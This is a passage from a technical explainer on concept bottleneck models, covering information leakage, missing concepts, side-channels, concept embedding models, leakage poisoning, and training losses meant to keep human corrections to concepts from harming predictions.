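- An ordinary classifier shows which changes to an embedding affect the label.

The ordinary classifier is needed because a pretrained model's embeddings contain a great deal that is irrelevant to the task. For an embedding a, let p be the classifier's predicted probability of a positive label and g the gradient of its score, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Averaging p(1 − p)ggᵀ over examples near the boundary between the two labels gives a matrix F. The similarity between q and d is then

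qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd).

It runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on differences that do not affect the predicted label. The frustration of a pair of known concepts is the largest value of |S_rj × S_lj| among the directions that meet the condition, or zero if none does.

In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, frustration was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.005). When the same calculation used ordinary geometric similarity, the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

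A hidden concept can also limit accuracy by opposing a known one. Suppose the label is positive when k + u > 0, where k is a known concept and u a hidden one. Let k be normally distributed with variance 1, and let u equal ρk plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. In this simple case, Parisini and colleagues' formula for the best accuracy from the known concept alone becomes

½ + (1/π) arctan |1 + ρ|.

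The best accuracy is 75% if the concepts are unrelated (ρ = 0), 81% if u tends to reinforce k (ρ = 0.5) and 65% if it tends to oppose k (ρ = −0.5). A classifier with access to both concepts would be right every time. Across 600 synthetic datasets, CBMs were likewise less accurate with frustration than without it, while ordinary classifiers did about as well with frustration as with reinforcement.

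Parisini and colleagues then tested the effect of adding the missing concept in two tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment, which tends to rise with both. The second was to tell gulls from terns, with "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape" as the known concepts and "solid wing pattern" as the missing one. In both tasks, adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two. The model learned different directions for those two concepts, and the new directions were more consistent with the autoencoder's.

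This is modest evidence. The p-value was 0.049 in both tasks and came from ten rounds of cross-validation with overlapping training sets. The researchers also chose three concepts that they already knew to be frustrated, so they tested only whether the measure responds to a known gap.

Frustration is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a concept to be missing. The missing third concept in the majority task is independent of the other two, so it has no relations with them that could conflict. Three mutually exclusive wing colours are negatively correlated with one another, which is a frustrated pattern even if all three are on the concept list.

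The score also depends on the ordinary classifier. If its gradient pointed in the same direction for every input, all similarities would be 1 or −1, and their signs could not conflict. The best possible classifier for the 600 synthetic datasets has this property, so any frustration measured there must come from imperfections in the trained classifiers.

Even a successful search yields only a direction, which still needs a name. Discover-then-Name uses CLIP to find the best-matching phrase in a vocabulary, but that phrase can still describe the direction poorly. According to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Incremental Residual CBMs (2024) apply the same idea to incomplete concept sets. They first add unnamed directions that capture the missing information, then try to match these to concepts that people understand, so a direction with no match stays unnamed.

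### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Language models can also serve as the concept encoder. *Measuring What Matters* describes "typed decision models", in which a developer writes fixed questions, a language model answers each by choosing from a set of options, and a rule turns the answers into a decision. For example, such a system might decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. The concepts are hard if the rule uses only the chosen options, but they are soft and can leak if it also uses the language model's probabilities for those options.

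In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) put a concept bottleneck inside Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. No suitable concept list existed for text on this scale, so they developed a procedure similar to the one for label-free CBMs. It extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. An annotator model then used these concepts to label passages containing over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

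Just before Steerling-8B chooses a token, it represents the context as a vector h, which is a sum of three parts:

h = h_known + h_unknown + h_residual.

The first part comes from the named concepts. The second comes from concepts that the model discovered during training and that have no names, and the third holds whatever is left over. The score for a token y is the product of h with a fixed vector W_y, so it splits exactly into three contributions:

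hᵀW_y = h_knownᵀW_y + h_unknownᵀW_y + h_residualᵀW_y.

Suppose the token "guilty" has a score of 3.0, of which 2.1 comes from the named concepts, 0.6 from the discovered ones and 0.3 from the remainder. If "court proceedings" accounts for 1.5 of the 2.1, removing that concept lowers the score to 1.5. Users can steer the model's text by strengthening or weakening concepts like this, without retraining.

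The bottleneck reduces performance somewhat. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments that varied computing power by a factor of about a thousand, the reduction in performance did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the named concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

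The exact split shows how much each part contributed, but not whether a named part contains only what its name suggests. The strength of "court proceedings" could also vary with a text's tone, just as the value for "fur" varied with the animal's species.

Separating named from unnamed information is also difficult. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier model type, the concept bottleneck generative model, which uses a training penalty to keep the named and unnamed parts at right angles. But vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. If s is 1 for texts about sport and −1 for all others, the vectors (s, 0) and (0, s) are always at right angles, yet you can tell from either one whether the text is about sport.

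Madsen and colleagues explain that the earlier model has an unnamed part because a fixed set of concepts cannot capture everything in the input. Even with more than 33,000 named concepts, Steerling-8B has two parts for information those concepts do not cover.

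## How can a model use information that a fixed concept set lacks?

When a fixed concept set lacks some of the information needed to predict the label, a hard bottleneck discards that information. Other designs pass it to the label predictor, either through unnamed variables alongside the concepts or inside a long vector for each concept. These designs recover much of the lost accuracy, but users cannot read the extra information, and correcting the concepts does not remove it.

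### Accepting lower accuracy

Without the third concept in the majority task, a hard CBM with independent training is right at most 75% of the time. But its predicted label depends only on the two listed concepts, so a user who corrects both knows exactly what the prediction is based on.

The loss of accuracy depends on the concept set. It was too small to measure for the knee X-rays, but hard CBMs were more than 65 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network on PartImageNet, which has few concepts for its many classes.

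A better encoder can recover some accuracy without adding a path around the concepts. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, give the encoder a second output that predicts the label directly from its internal features. This output is used only in training, and the final label still comes from the concepts. With CUB's complete concept set, accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 80.1% for an ordinary joint CBM. Rounding the concept values during training reduced accuracy only to 82.1%. The method can reduce encoder errors, but it cannot raise the maximum accuracy that a hard, independently trained model can reach when concepts are missing.

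### A side-channel of latent concepts

Havasi and colleagues keep the hard concepts and add a side-channel, a set of L latent concepts z that are also 0 or 1 but have no names or annotations. The encoder predicts both c and z from the input, and the label predictor uses both. Training maximises the average over the training examples of

log p(c | x) + log Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | c, z).

The first term rewards correct predictions of the named concepts. The second rewards correct label predictions from the true concepts and the latent values that the encoder infers. Because the second term uses the true concepts, the model cannot improve it by distorting its concept predictions.

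The sum has 2ᴸ terms, too many to compute when L is 100. The model instead draws latent values at random, and training makes a draw more likely when it leads to a high probability for the correct label. In the majority task, one latent concept would be enough to raise accuracy from 75% to 100% if it learned to match the missing third concept.

The same model can also predict the label from the named concepts alone, by averaging over the latent ones:

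p(y | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) p(y | c, z).

Here p(z | c) is the probability of each latent combination among examples with the same named concepts. It is estimated by the same small network that Havasi and colleagues use for their completeness score. In the majority task, the third concept is present half the time regardless of the other two. If both named concepts are present, the label is positive for either value of z, so the average is 1. If only one is present, the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. An ideal hard CBM without a side-channel would give the same probabilities.

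A clinician could therefore ask for both predictions. If they differ, the model's answer depends on something that the concept list does not show.

Havasi and colleagues tested the design by withholding groups of concepts from the hospital and bird data. They used 20 latent concepts for the hospital data and 100 for the birds, because using more brought no significant improvement. With the side-channel on, accuracy matched that of a soft joint CBM trained on the same reduced list. With the latent concepts averaged out, it matched that of a hard CBM with no side-channel. Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side-channel captures exactly the information that the soft model leaks. Equal accuracy makes this plausible but does not prove it, since two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

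Interventions still worked in models trained on reduced concept lists. On the hospital data, they were as effective as in a hard model trained on the full list. On the bird data, they were less effective when the list had only one or two groups of concepts, but models with more groups quickly matched the hard model.

These results show that the side-channel did not make corrections useless by encoding the label itself. The training objective does not prevent this, and the twenty latent concepts have about a million possible combinations, more than enough to encode the warning score's 16 values. A likely reason is that the label predictor trained on true concept values, which are more reliable than anything the encoder infers from the input.

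Adding a side-channel makes training take longer. In Havasi and colleagues' approximate timings, the autoregressive model for the hospital data took about 2.6 hours to train with a side-channel and just under an hour without one. On the bird data, the side-channel added only about 15 minutes to a training time of 4.6 hours.

### An unconstrained residual

A simpler approach is to give the label predictor extra unnamed, unrestricted real numbers. A hybrid CBM places them alongside the concept values, as Mahinpei and colleagues did with their free node. A residual post-hoc CBM computes one score from the concepts and another from the unnamed numbers, then adds the two scores.

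*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared these models on complete and reduced concept sets. The reduced sets kept a random quarter of the bird concepts and a random tenth of the animal concepts. The table gives each model's label accuracy. The last two models in the table represent concepts as vectors.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth |
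|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Soft joint CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid CBM | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0% | 48.9% | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Residual post-hoc CBM | 71.8% | 70.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

The residual recovered almost all of the accuracy that the post-hoc CBM lost on the reduced sets. But a model whose accuracy hardly depends on its concept list may not be using its concepts much. For example, if the concepts contribute +1 or −1 to the score for "severe" and the residual contributes +5 or −5, correcting a concept can lower the score from 6 to 4 but can't change its sign, so the answer stays the same.

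In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that hybrid CBMs' accuracy changed little whether their concepts were corrected or set to wrong values. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model which relies too heavily on an unnamed channel is in effect an ordinary network.

Researchers also differ on whether to call this leakage. If leakage means extra information in the concept values, information passed alongside those values does not count. Espinosa Zarlenga counts it as leakage, treating the unnamed values as a representation that all the concepts share.

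### Measuring how much a model relies on its side-channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes a direct test that also works for models with concept vectors. The test replaces the side-channel's value with one that does not depend on the input, then checks whether the predicted label changes. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the label stays the same. If 600 of 1,000 test predictions do not change, the score is 60%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this case, but the inequality it uses gives about 56% to 64%.

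When concepts are missing, high accuracy and a high SIS conflict. In the majority task, a model with a side-channel can always be right, but with the side-channel off, it has only the two listed concepts and is right 75% of the time. Turning off the side-channel therefore changes 25% of its predictions, so the SIS is 75%. In general, if turning off the side-channel lowers accuracy by 25 points, at least 25% of the predictions must have changed.

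A model can have a high SIS and still rely heavily on the side-channel when one label is rare. If 95% of patients are healthy and the model always predicts "healthy" from the concepts alone, a perfectly accurate model has an SIS of 95%, even though it detects every illness through the side-channel.

The SIS and the completeness score measure different things. Suppose the concepts determine the label, but the label predictor ignores them and uses a single unnamed number that also encodes the label. Completeness is still 1, because it measures whether the concepts contain enough information to predict the label, not whether the predictor uses them.

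Debot and Marra also use the comparison during training. They add to the loss a penalty that grows with the difference between the predictions with and without the side-channel. By setting the penalty's weight, a designer can choose how much accuracy to give up for less reliance on unnamed information.

They tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs whose concepts are insufficient to predict the label, and on adding two handwritten digits, where the digits' values are sufficient. In both tasks, models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on their side-channels, even when their label predictors were flexible enough to add the digits from the concepts. The penalty removed this unnecessary reliance, and the flexible models kept their high accuracy. Models with linear label predictors could not reduce their reliance and stay as accurate, because they needed the side-channel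 to represent combinations of concepts. A low SIS can therefore result from a label predictor that is too simple, even when no concept is missing.

On CelebA, the penalty sometimes reduced accuracy very little. The most accurate models with a linear label predictor reached 84.9% without it and 84.8% with it. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights for predicting whether a person is young from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. Corrections also improved accuracy more in models trained with the penalty.

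Two less direct methods worked less well. Randomly switching off the side-channel during training raised the SIS only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. Training the concept part to predict the label by itself raised the SIS only slightly.

### Concept vectors

A concept embedding model (CEM) puts the extra information inside the concepts' own representations. For each concept i, it computes two vectors from the input: vᵢ⁺ for "present" and vᵢ⁻ for "absent". It uses both to estimate the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, then mixes them:

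vᵢ = pᵢ vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. For the 112 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used vectors of 16 numbers, so the label predictor's input has 1,792 numbers instead of 112. The concept loss applies only to the probabilities pᵢ, so the vectors can hold other information as long as the concept can also be predicted from them.

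An intervention sets pᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. To prepare the model for this, training replaces each probability with the concept's true value a quarter of the time.

Suppose that, in the classifier of cats and dogs, the vector for "fur present" is (1, 1) for an image of a cat and (1, −1) for an image of a dog. The first number represents fur and the second the species. A user who confirms that a dog has fur selects (1, −1), so the model still classifies the image as a dog. In the ordinary soft CBM, the same correction overwrote the number that encoded the species and changed the answer to "cat". With the vector, the correction preserves the species information, but the user still sees only the probability of fur.

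The extra information in a CEM's vectors can make corrections much more useful when concepts are missing. In one CelebA task, the label was the combination of eight facial attributes, but the concept set included only six. Correcting all six still left four possible labels. After corrections, CEMs outperformed independent and sequential CBMs by a large margin, presumably because the CEMs' vectors contained information about the other two attributes.

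### Accuracy with 90% of the concepts removed

When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained CEMs on random subsets of the bird concepts, accuracy fell only slightly. It was 77.1% with all 112 concepts and 76.8% with 28. According to Parisini and colleagues, accuracy stayed essentially the same even with 90% of the concepts removed, which they take as evidence that it comes from leaked information. In their own experiments, CEMs predicted the label more accurately when their vectors contained more information about it, but not when they predicted the concepts more accurately.

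The 77% bird result alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of that size can support higher accuracy. Parisini and colleagues' predictor reached 83.6% from the true values of 22 bird concepts. The comparison with a soft CBM in the table above is stronger evidence. On the reduced bird set, the soft CBM's accuracy fell by 14.5 points, while the CEM's fell by 2.3.

In another test, a linear classifier predicted 84 concepts from the CEM's vectors for the other 28 with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% when it used a hybrid CBM's values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that the CEM's representations are more interpretable. The result could equally indicate interconcept leakage, since a vector named after one bird feature helps to predict others. But some of this accuracy must come from real correlations between the concepts, and the test has no baseline that uses the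 true values of the 28 concepts to show how much.

### Alignment leakage

Parisini and colleagues found another form of leakage in CEMs. They call a vector "aligned" if it matches the concept's true value, so vᵢ⁺ is aligned when the concept is present. An intervention always selects the aligned vector. Training with interventions can therefore reward a model for putting more information about the label into the aligned vector than into the other one. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and measure it as the difference in how much information the two vectors contain about the label.

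For example, suppose a photograph clearly shows fur. The encoder might put the species into the "present" vector and leave the "absent" vector empty. If the model estimates the probability of fur at 0.8, the informative vector has a weight of 0.8, and a user who confirms the fur raises that weight to 1. The prediction may improve, even though fur doesn't help distinguish a cat from a dog.

Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage in two of five datasets, the bird data and the majority task with correlated concepts. The leakage was stronger when training gave more weight to concept accuracy and included more interventions. They suggest that a similar mechanism may help explain why these CEMs often respond well to corrections. A rise in accuracy after a correction therefore does not prove that the model uses the concept as its name suggests.

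The encoder has to predict from the image which vector is aligned. If it mistakes a furry animal for a hairless one, it may put information about the species in the wrong vector, and a user's correction will then select the vector without that information. Alignment leakage should therefore help most when a user confirms the model's prediction.

### Leakage poisoning

Extra information can also be harmful when inputs differ from the training data. In the fur example, noise in a photograph of a cat might change the "present" vector from (1, 1) to (1, −3). When someone confirms that the fur is present, the model uses this vector and predicts "dog" with high confidence. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In an ordinary soft CBM, confirming the fur would replace the distorted value with 1, as it does for any other image.

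In one test, after every concept had been corrected, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on images with added black and white specks as on clean ones, but a CEM was much less accurate on the noisy images. Hybrid and residual models have the same weakness, because correcting the concepts doesn't change their unnamed values.

Their alternative, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part that is the same for every input and a residual part that depends on the input. For "present", the combined vector is

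vᵢ⁺ = aᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x),

where aᵢ⁺ is the fixed part, rᵢ⁺(x) the residual and H(pᵢ) the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. The vector for "absent" has the same form. If the model is 99% sure of a concept, it keeps 92% of the residual. At 80% it keeps 28%, and at 50% it drops the residual completely. The idea is that unfamiliar images usually make concept predictions less certain.

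Training also adds a second label loss that uses only the fixed parts and the true concepts, so the label predictor learns to work without the residuals. Training removes some residuals at random too, and the finished model averages 50 predictions made with different residuals missing.

The researchers checked whether a corrected model was at least as accurate as a predictor that knew only the corrected concepts. Among the models with a path for extra information, only MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and part of the CelebA test, where the concept labels are unreliable. On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM on the birds and slightly less accurate on the animals.

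Without corrections, noise in 5% of the pixels still lowered accuracy on the reduced bird set to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM, from more than 74% for both on clean photographs.

MixCEM can drop harmful information only if the unfamiliar input makes it uncertain about a concept. A strange background might distort the residual while the bird's wings stay clear, and the model would keep most of the distortion. MixCEM also drops useful information when a familiar image does not show a concept. If noise hides a concept from the expert too, the expert cannot correct the model's prediction of it.

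Extra information does not always make a model less robust. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou gave each bird species a typical background colour during training, then weakened this link in the test images. Without corrections, CEMs were right 34.0% of the time, independent CBMs 30.9% and an ordinary network 27.7%. The margins of error were between two and three points, so CEMs' advantage over independent CBMs is uncertain. Leakage poisoning is mainly a reason to test a model on unfamiliar inputs both with and without corrections.

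### The options compared

| Option | Accuracy with missing concepts | What the user sees | What an intervention changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | No higher than the true concepts allow | Everything the label depends on | The concept's value, with no hidden information left behind | Lost accuracy |
| Side-channel of latent concepts | Similar to a soft joint CBM, or to a hard CBM with the side-channel off | The named concepts, and the label with and without the side-channel | The concept's value, but not the side-channel | Longer training, especially for simple models |
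| Unconstrained residual | Close to an ordinary network | The named concepts, but not what the residual contains | The concept's value, though the label may hardly respond | Little extra computation, but a high risk of bypassing the concepts |
| Concept vectors (CEM) | Similar to an ordinary network or higher | Each concept's probability, but not what its vector contains | Which of two vectors the model uses, with the hidden information still inside | Up to 10% more time per training pass on large datasets, and a risk of leakage poisoning |
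| Vectors with a variable residual (MixCEM) | Similar to a CEM | The same as in a CEM | Which vector the model uses, with less hidden information if the model was unsure | More parameters and settings than a CEM |

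## Can leakage be harmless when concepts are missing?

Some leakage is harmless in the limited sense that a model can use information from outside its concept set and still give better answers when a user corrects its concepts. Researchers disagree about what guarantees that corrections will help, and about whether people can understand such a model.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because when the concept set is insufficient, the predictor needs label information from outside the concepts to be accurate.

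### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation Ĉᵢ splits into two parts that meet two conditions. An intervention changes the first part, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the second, the residual Rᵢ, alone. With R for all the residuals together and "−i" for "every concept except i", the conditions are:

- **Residual sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual holds all the label information that the input has and the concepts lack.
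- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention changes tells as much about the label as the true concept does.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls the first condition, residual sufficiency, "sufficiency". It is a property of a trained model, and a model can have it even when its concept set is very poor. The sufficiency of a concept set is different because it depends only on the data and the list of concepts, so no training method can change it.

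In the majority task with the third concept missing, I(Y; X | C) is 0.5 bits. A residual that stores the third concept provides those 0.5 bits, but so does one that stores the label itself, and a model with that residual could ignore its concepts. Localisation is meant to exclude this case. Once the residual reveals the label, the first concept adds 0 bits, whereas its true value should add 0.31 bits to what the second concept provides about the label.

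The localisation formula does not always match this intention. If the residual stores the third concept, which seems ideal, the first concept adds 0.5 bits instead of 0.31, because a concept in this task becomes more informative when the other two are known. The definition requires only approximate equality and sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether this model satisfies it.

Both conditions concern only the representation, not how the label predictor uses it. A hybrid CBM keeps its unnamed values separate from its concepts by design, but its predictor may still rely little on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore says that benign leakage is necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections, but does not guarantee responsiveness on its own.

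### The intervention loss

To encourage residual sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. This intervention loss, L_int, is the label loss after every predicted concept has been replaced with its true value:

L_int = average of −log q(Y | C, R),

where q is the probability that the label predictor gives to the correct label. The proof that minimising L_int maximises residual sufficiency has four steps:

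1. The average loss equals H(Y | C, R) plus a term that measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones.
2. The best possible predictor brings that term to zero, which leaves H(Y | C, R).
3. By the chain rule, H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).
4. The encoder cannot change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data. It can therefore lower the loss only by raising I(Y; R | C), which the data processing inequality caps at I(Y; X | C).

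In the majority task, the loss cannot fall below 0.5 bits with an empty residual, but it reaches zero if the residual stores the third concept.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- A full correction gives the label predictor exactly the true concepts and a residual.
- The label loss is the usual logarithmic one.
- The label predictor is flexible enough to express the true probabilities.
- Training finds the minimum of the loss over the true data distribution, not just over a limited sample.

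The last assumption can fail badly. Espinosa Zarlenga also tested the method on SUN Attributes, a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. To stop the residual from memorising training images, he randomly switched off 75% of its values during training.

The intervention loss requires only one more pass through the label predictor, and adding it to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10%. Independent training is the extreme case of this loss, in which the label predictor learns only from corrected concepts.

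### Why localisation might follow

Minimising L_int does not ensure localisation, because the loss also reaches zero when the residual stores the label instead of the missing concept. Espinosa Zarlenga still expects localisation to emerge because of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions when several fit the data.

He reasons that a full correction puts the true concept value in a fixed place, where the label predictor can use it. The encoder then needs to supply only what is missing. To make the predictor ignore that place, the encoder would have to compute the concept a second time and store it somewhere else, which is harder.

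This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on bird photographs without a concept loss, but applied L_int to 22 of its internal values as if they were concepts. Correcting those values then improved the network's accuracy, and the values predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. The network still learned from concept labels, because L_int inserts them during training. The result shows that corrections during training can teach a network which internal value should represent a concept, but it doesn't show that simplicity is the reason.

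### The experiment with 22 bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment, mentioned earlier, compares an independent CBM with a hybrid CBM that has 500 unnamed values, both using 22 bird concepts. The concepts came from seven of CUB's 28 attribute groups, chosen at random. The hybrid model's training included L_int at a weight of 5, and both models had linear label predictors.

| Measure | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independent CBM |
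|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Top five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 (a second training run) |

For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted the inputs that two models' lists shared. The overlap between the hybrid and independent models was almost as large as the overlap between two independent models. Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.01. Named concepts took most of the top places in the hybrid model, even though any of its 522 inputs could have ranked there.

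L_int also made corrections affect other models that had hardly responded to them before, including logit CBMs and concept embedding models trained without simulated interventions. The benefit depends on where the hidden information is. On the animal data with 9 of 85 concepts, soft joint CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but their accuracy fell as corrections overwrote the values that carried the extra information.

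Missing concepts probably explain only part of the 26-point difference in accuracy. Parisini and colleagues reached 83.6% using the true values of 22 bird concepts and a more flexible label predictor. The independent CBM scored 36 points lower, so much of its shortfall must come from wrongly predicted concepts or from its linear predictor. The unnamed values in the hybrid model may therefore be making up for wrongly predicted concepts as well as missing ones.

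### A counterexample

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues proved that residual sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, as did Christopher Banerji, who also co-wrote Parisini and colleagues' critique of leakage.

Their proof constructs a model in which a correct intervention makes predictions worse. In a medical example, suppose a patient needs one extra day in hospital if a named finding C is present and three more if an unnamed sign U is present, so the number of extra days is Y = C + 3U. C and U are independent, each is present in half of patients, and the scan shows both. The encoder gets C wrong for one patient in ten.

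The residual is 1 when the predicted finding and U differ, and 0 when they are the same. The label predictor recovers U by comparing the residual with the predicted finding. This works even when the predicted finding is wrong, because the encoder used the same wrong value to compute the residual. But if a clinician corrects the finding and the residual stays fixed, the comparison gives the wrong value of U.

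The table lists the four cases in which the encoder makes a mistake.

| Finding C | Sign U | True days | Predicted finding | Residual | Predicted days | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | present | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| present | absent | 1 | absent | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| absent | present | 3 | present | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| present | present | 4 | absent | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each of these predictions is off by one day before the correction and by three days after it. The mean squared error over all patients rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, if the encoder errs with probability p and the unnamed sign adds b days, it rises from p to b²p.

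Localisation holds exactly because both sides of its formula equal 1 bit. But the formula compares only amounts of information. Once the residual is known, the predicted finding fully reveals U, which a user would not expect from a value named after C.

Residual sufficiency holds only approximately. The scan provides 1 bit of information about the label beyond the true finding, and the residual captures 0.53 bits of it. Lowering the encoder's error rate to one in a thousand raises the captured amount to 0.99 bits. But if the sign adds 100 days, correcting the finding with this more accurate encoder still raises the average squared error from 0.001 to 10. Verghese and colleagues conclude that the harm can be arbitrarily large no matter how close the conditions are to holding exactly.

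### What the counterexample rules out

The theorem shows that meeting the two conditions does not guarantee that corrections are safe. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representation alone could guarantee this, and the theorem is a concrete example.

The harm can be "arbitrarily large" only in absolute terms, because it grows with the scale of the label. As a share of the label's variance, it is always below 4p. This share is 32% in the first version of the hospital example and 0.4% in the second, which comes closer to satisfying residual sufficiency. Correction doesn't change the proportion of wrong predictions, since the model is wrong for the same patients before and after.

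The label predictor in the proof is also fitted to uncorrected concepts. An encoder that stored U directly would have the same error before correction and none after it. Ordinary training doesn't favour either code, but L_int strongly favours storing U. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training with L_int would produce the harmful model.

Residual sufficiency holds only approximately in the proof, but a small change to the example shows that even exact residual sufficiency would not prevent harm. Let the residual store U and a flag that is 1 whenever the predicted finding is wrong. The label predictor reverses the finding when the flag is 1, so it is always right. If a clinician corrects the finding, the flag is still 1, so the predictor reverses the correct value and is wrong for one patient in ten. Both conditions now hold exactly. Such a model is unlikely in practice, because an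 encoder that could detect its own mistakes would lower the concept loss by fixing them.

Finally, the proof assumes that the residual stays fixed during a correction. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model that updates it. For each input, the model estimates the covariance between each unnamed value and each concept. If a correction moves a concept's logit by 4 and the covariance is half the concept's variance, the unnamed value's logit moves by 2. This could in principle repair the code in the hospital example, where the residual should change whenever the finding does. The model also trains with a version of L_int that uses the updated residual.

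### Correcting a few concepts

L_int concerns only the case in which a user corrects every concept. Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm for any set S of corrected concepts:

η(S) = average label loss after correcting S − average label loss with no correction.

A positive value means the corrections did harm. This is called endpoint harm if S contains every concept and partial harm if it contains only some.

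Partial harm can occur without any leakage. In the example of two socks in dim light, the label is whether they match. An encoder could always report a pair of colours consistent with its input, but guess which pair. For a mismatched pair, it may report "left black, right navy" when the reverse is true. The predicted label is still always right. If a user corrects the left sock and the model doesn't update the right one, half of the pairs become inconsistent and accuracy falls to 50%. Correcting both socks restores it to 100%. L_int would not detect this problem, because the model makes no mistakes when both concepts are corrected.

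Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that raises the label loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S)).

Here ℓ(S) is the label loss for one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. If the loss goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 0.3 over two corrections, the first adds a penalty of 0.2 and the second adds none. A model with 50 concepts has too many possible correction sequences to check, so training samples five steps for each batch of examples. The penalty changes only the residual and the label predictor, so the model cannot reduce it by distorting its concept predictions.

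### How much harm the two losses prevent

Verghese and colleagues trained 10,500 hybrid CBMs on a synthetic task with five known concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones. They tested all 120 orders in which a user could correct the five known concepts. Without L_int or L_mono, 84% of these orders led to harm at some point. L_int removed the average endpoint harm but not the partial harm. Adding L_mono reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Moderate weights for the two losses changed label accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

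They then used their 80 sets of 50 bird attributes, testing 512 random orders of correction for each model. The results below are averages over the 80 sets:

- With neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the label loss by 0.0198.
- With L_int, correcting all 50 lowered the label loss by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful intermediate step, and the largest partial harm was 0.0054.
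- With both losses, 51.4% of the orders included a harmful step, and the largest partial harm was 0.0004.

Label accuracy was about 78% in all three cases. The squared error of the concept predictions rose from 0.141 with neither loss to 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both.

The percentages make the problem look bigger than it was, because an order counted as harmful if the loss rose by more than 0.00000001 at any point. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability given to the correct species by about half a percent of its value, for example from 78% to 77.6%.

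The benefit of corrections was just as small. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts raised the probability of the correct species by only about 0.2% of its value. The models evidently relied mostly on their 32 unnamed values. Some of the "true" values in this version of CUB are wrong, which may also have reduced the benefit.

A model that ignored every correction would have no intervention harm and a monotonic loss of zero. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) proposes a baseline for methods that use a special training loss to reduce harm. The baseline takes a trained model and scales down the effect of each correction on its output. If it reduces harm equally well, the special loss may have done little more than make the model less responsive to corrections.

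Less informative concept sets were modestly associated with more harm. An increase of one standard deviation in the information left unexplained was associated with increases of 0.13 standard deviations in endpoint harm and 0.19 in harmful orders. Even the best of these sets was far from sufficient, so the experiment provides little evidence about sets that are nearly sufficient.

### Can people understand a model with benign leakage?

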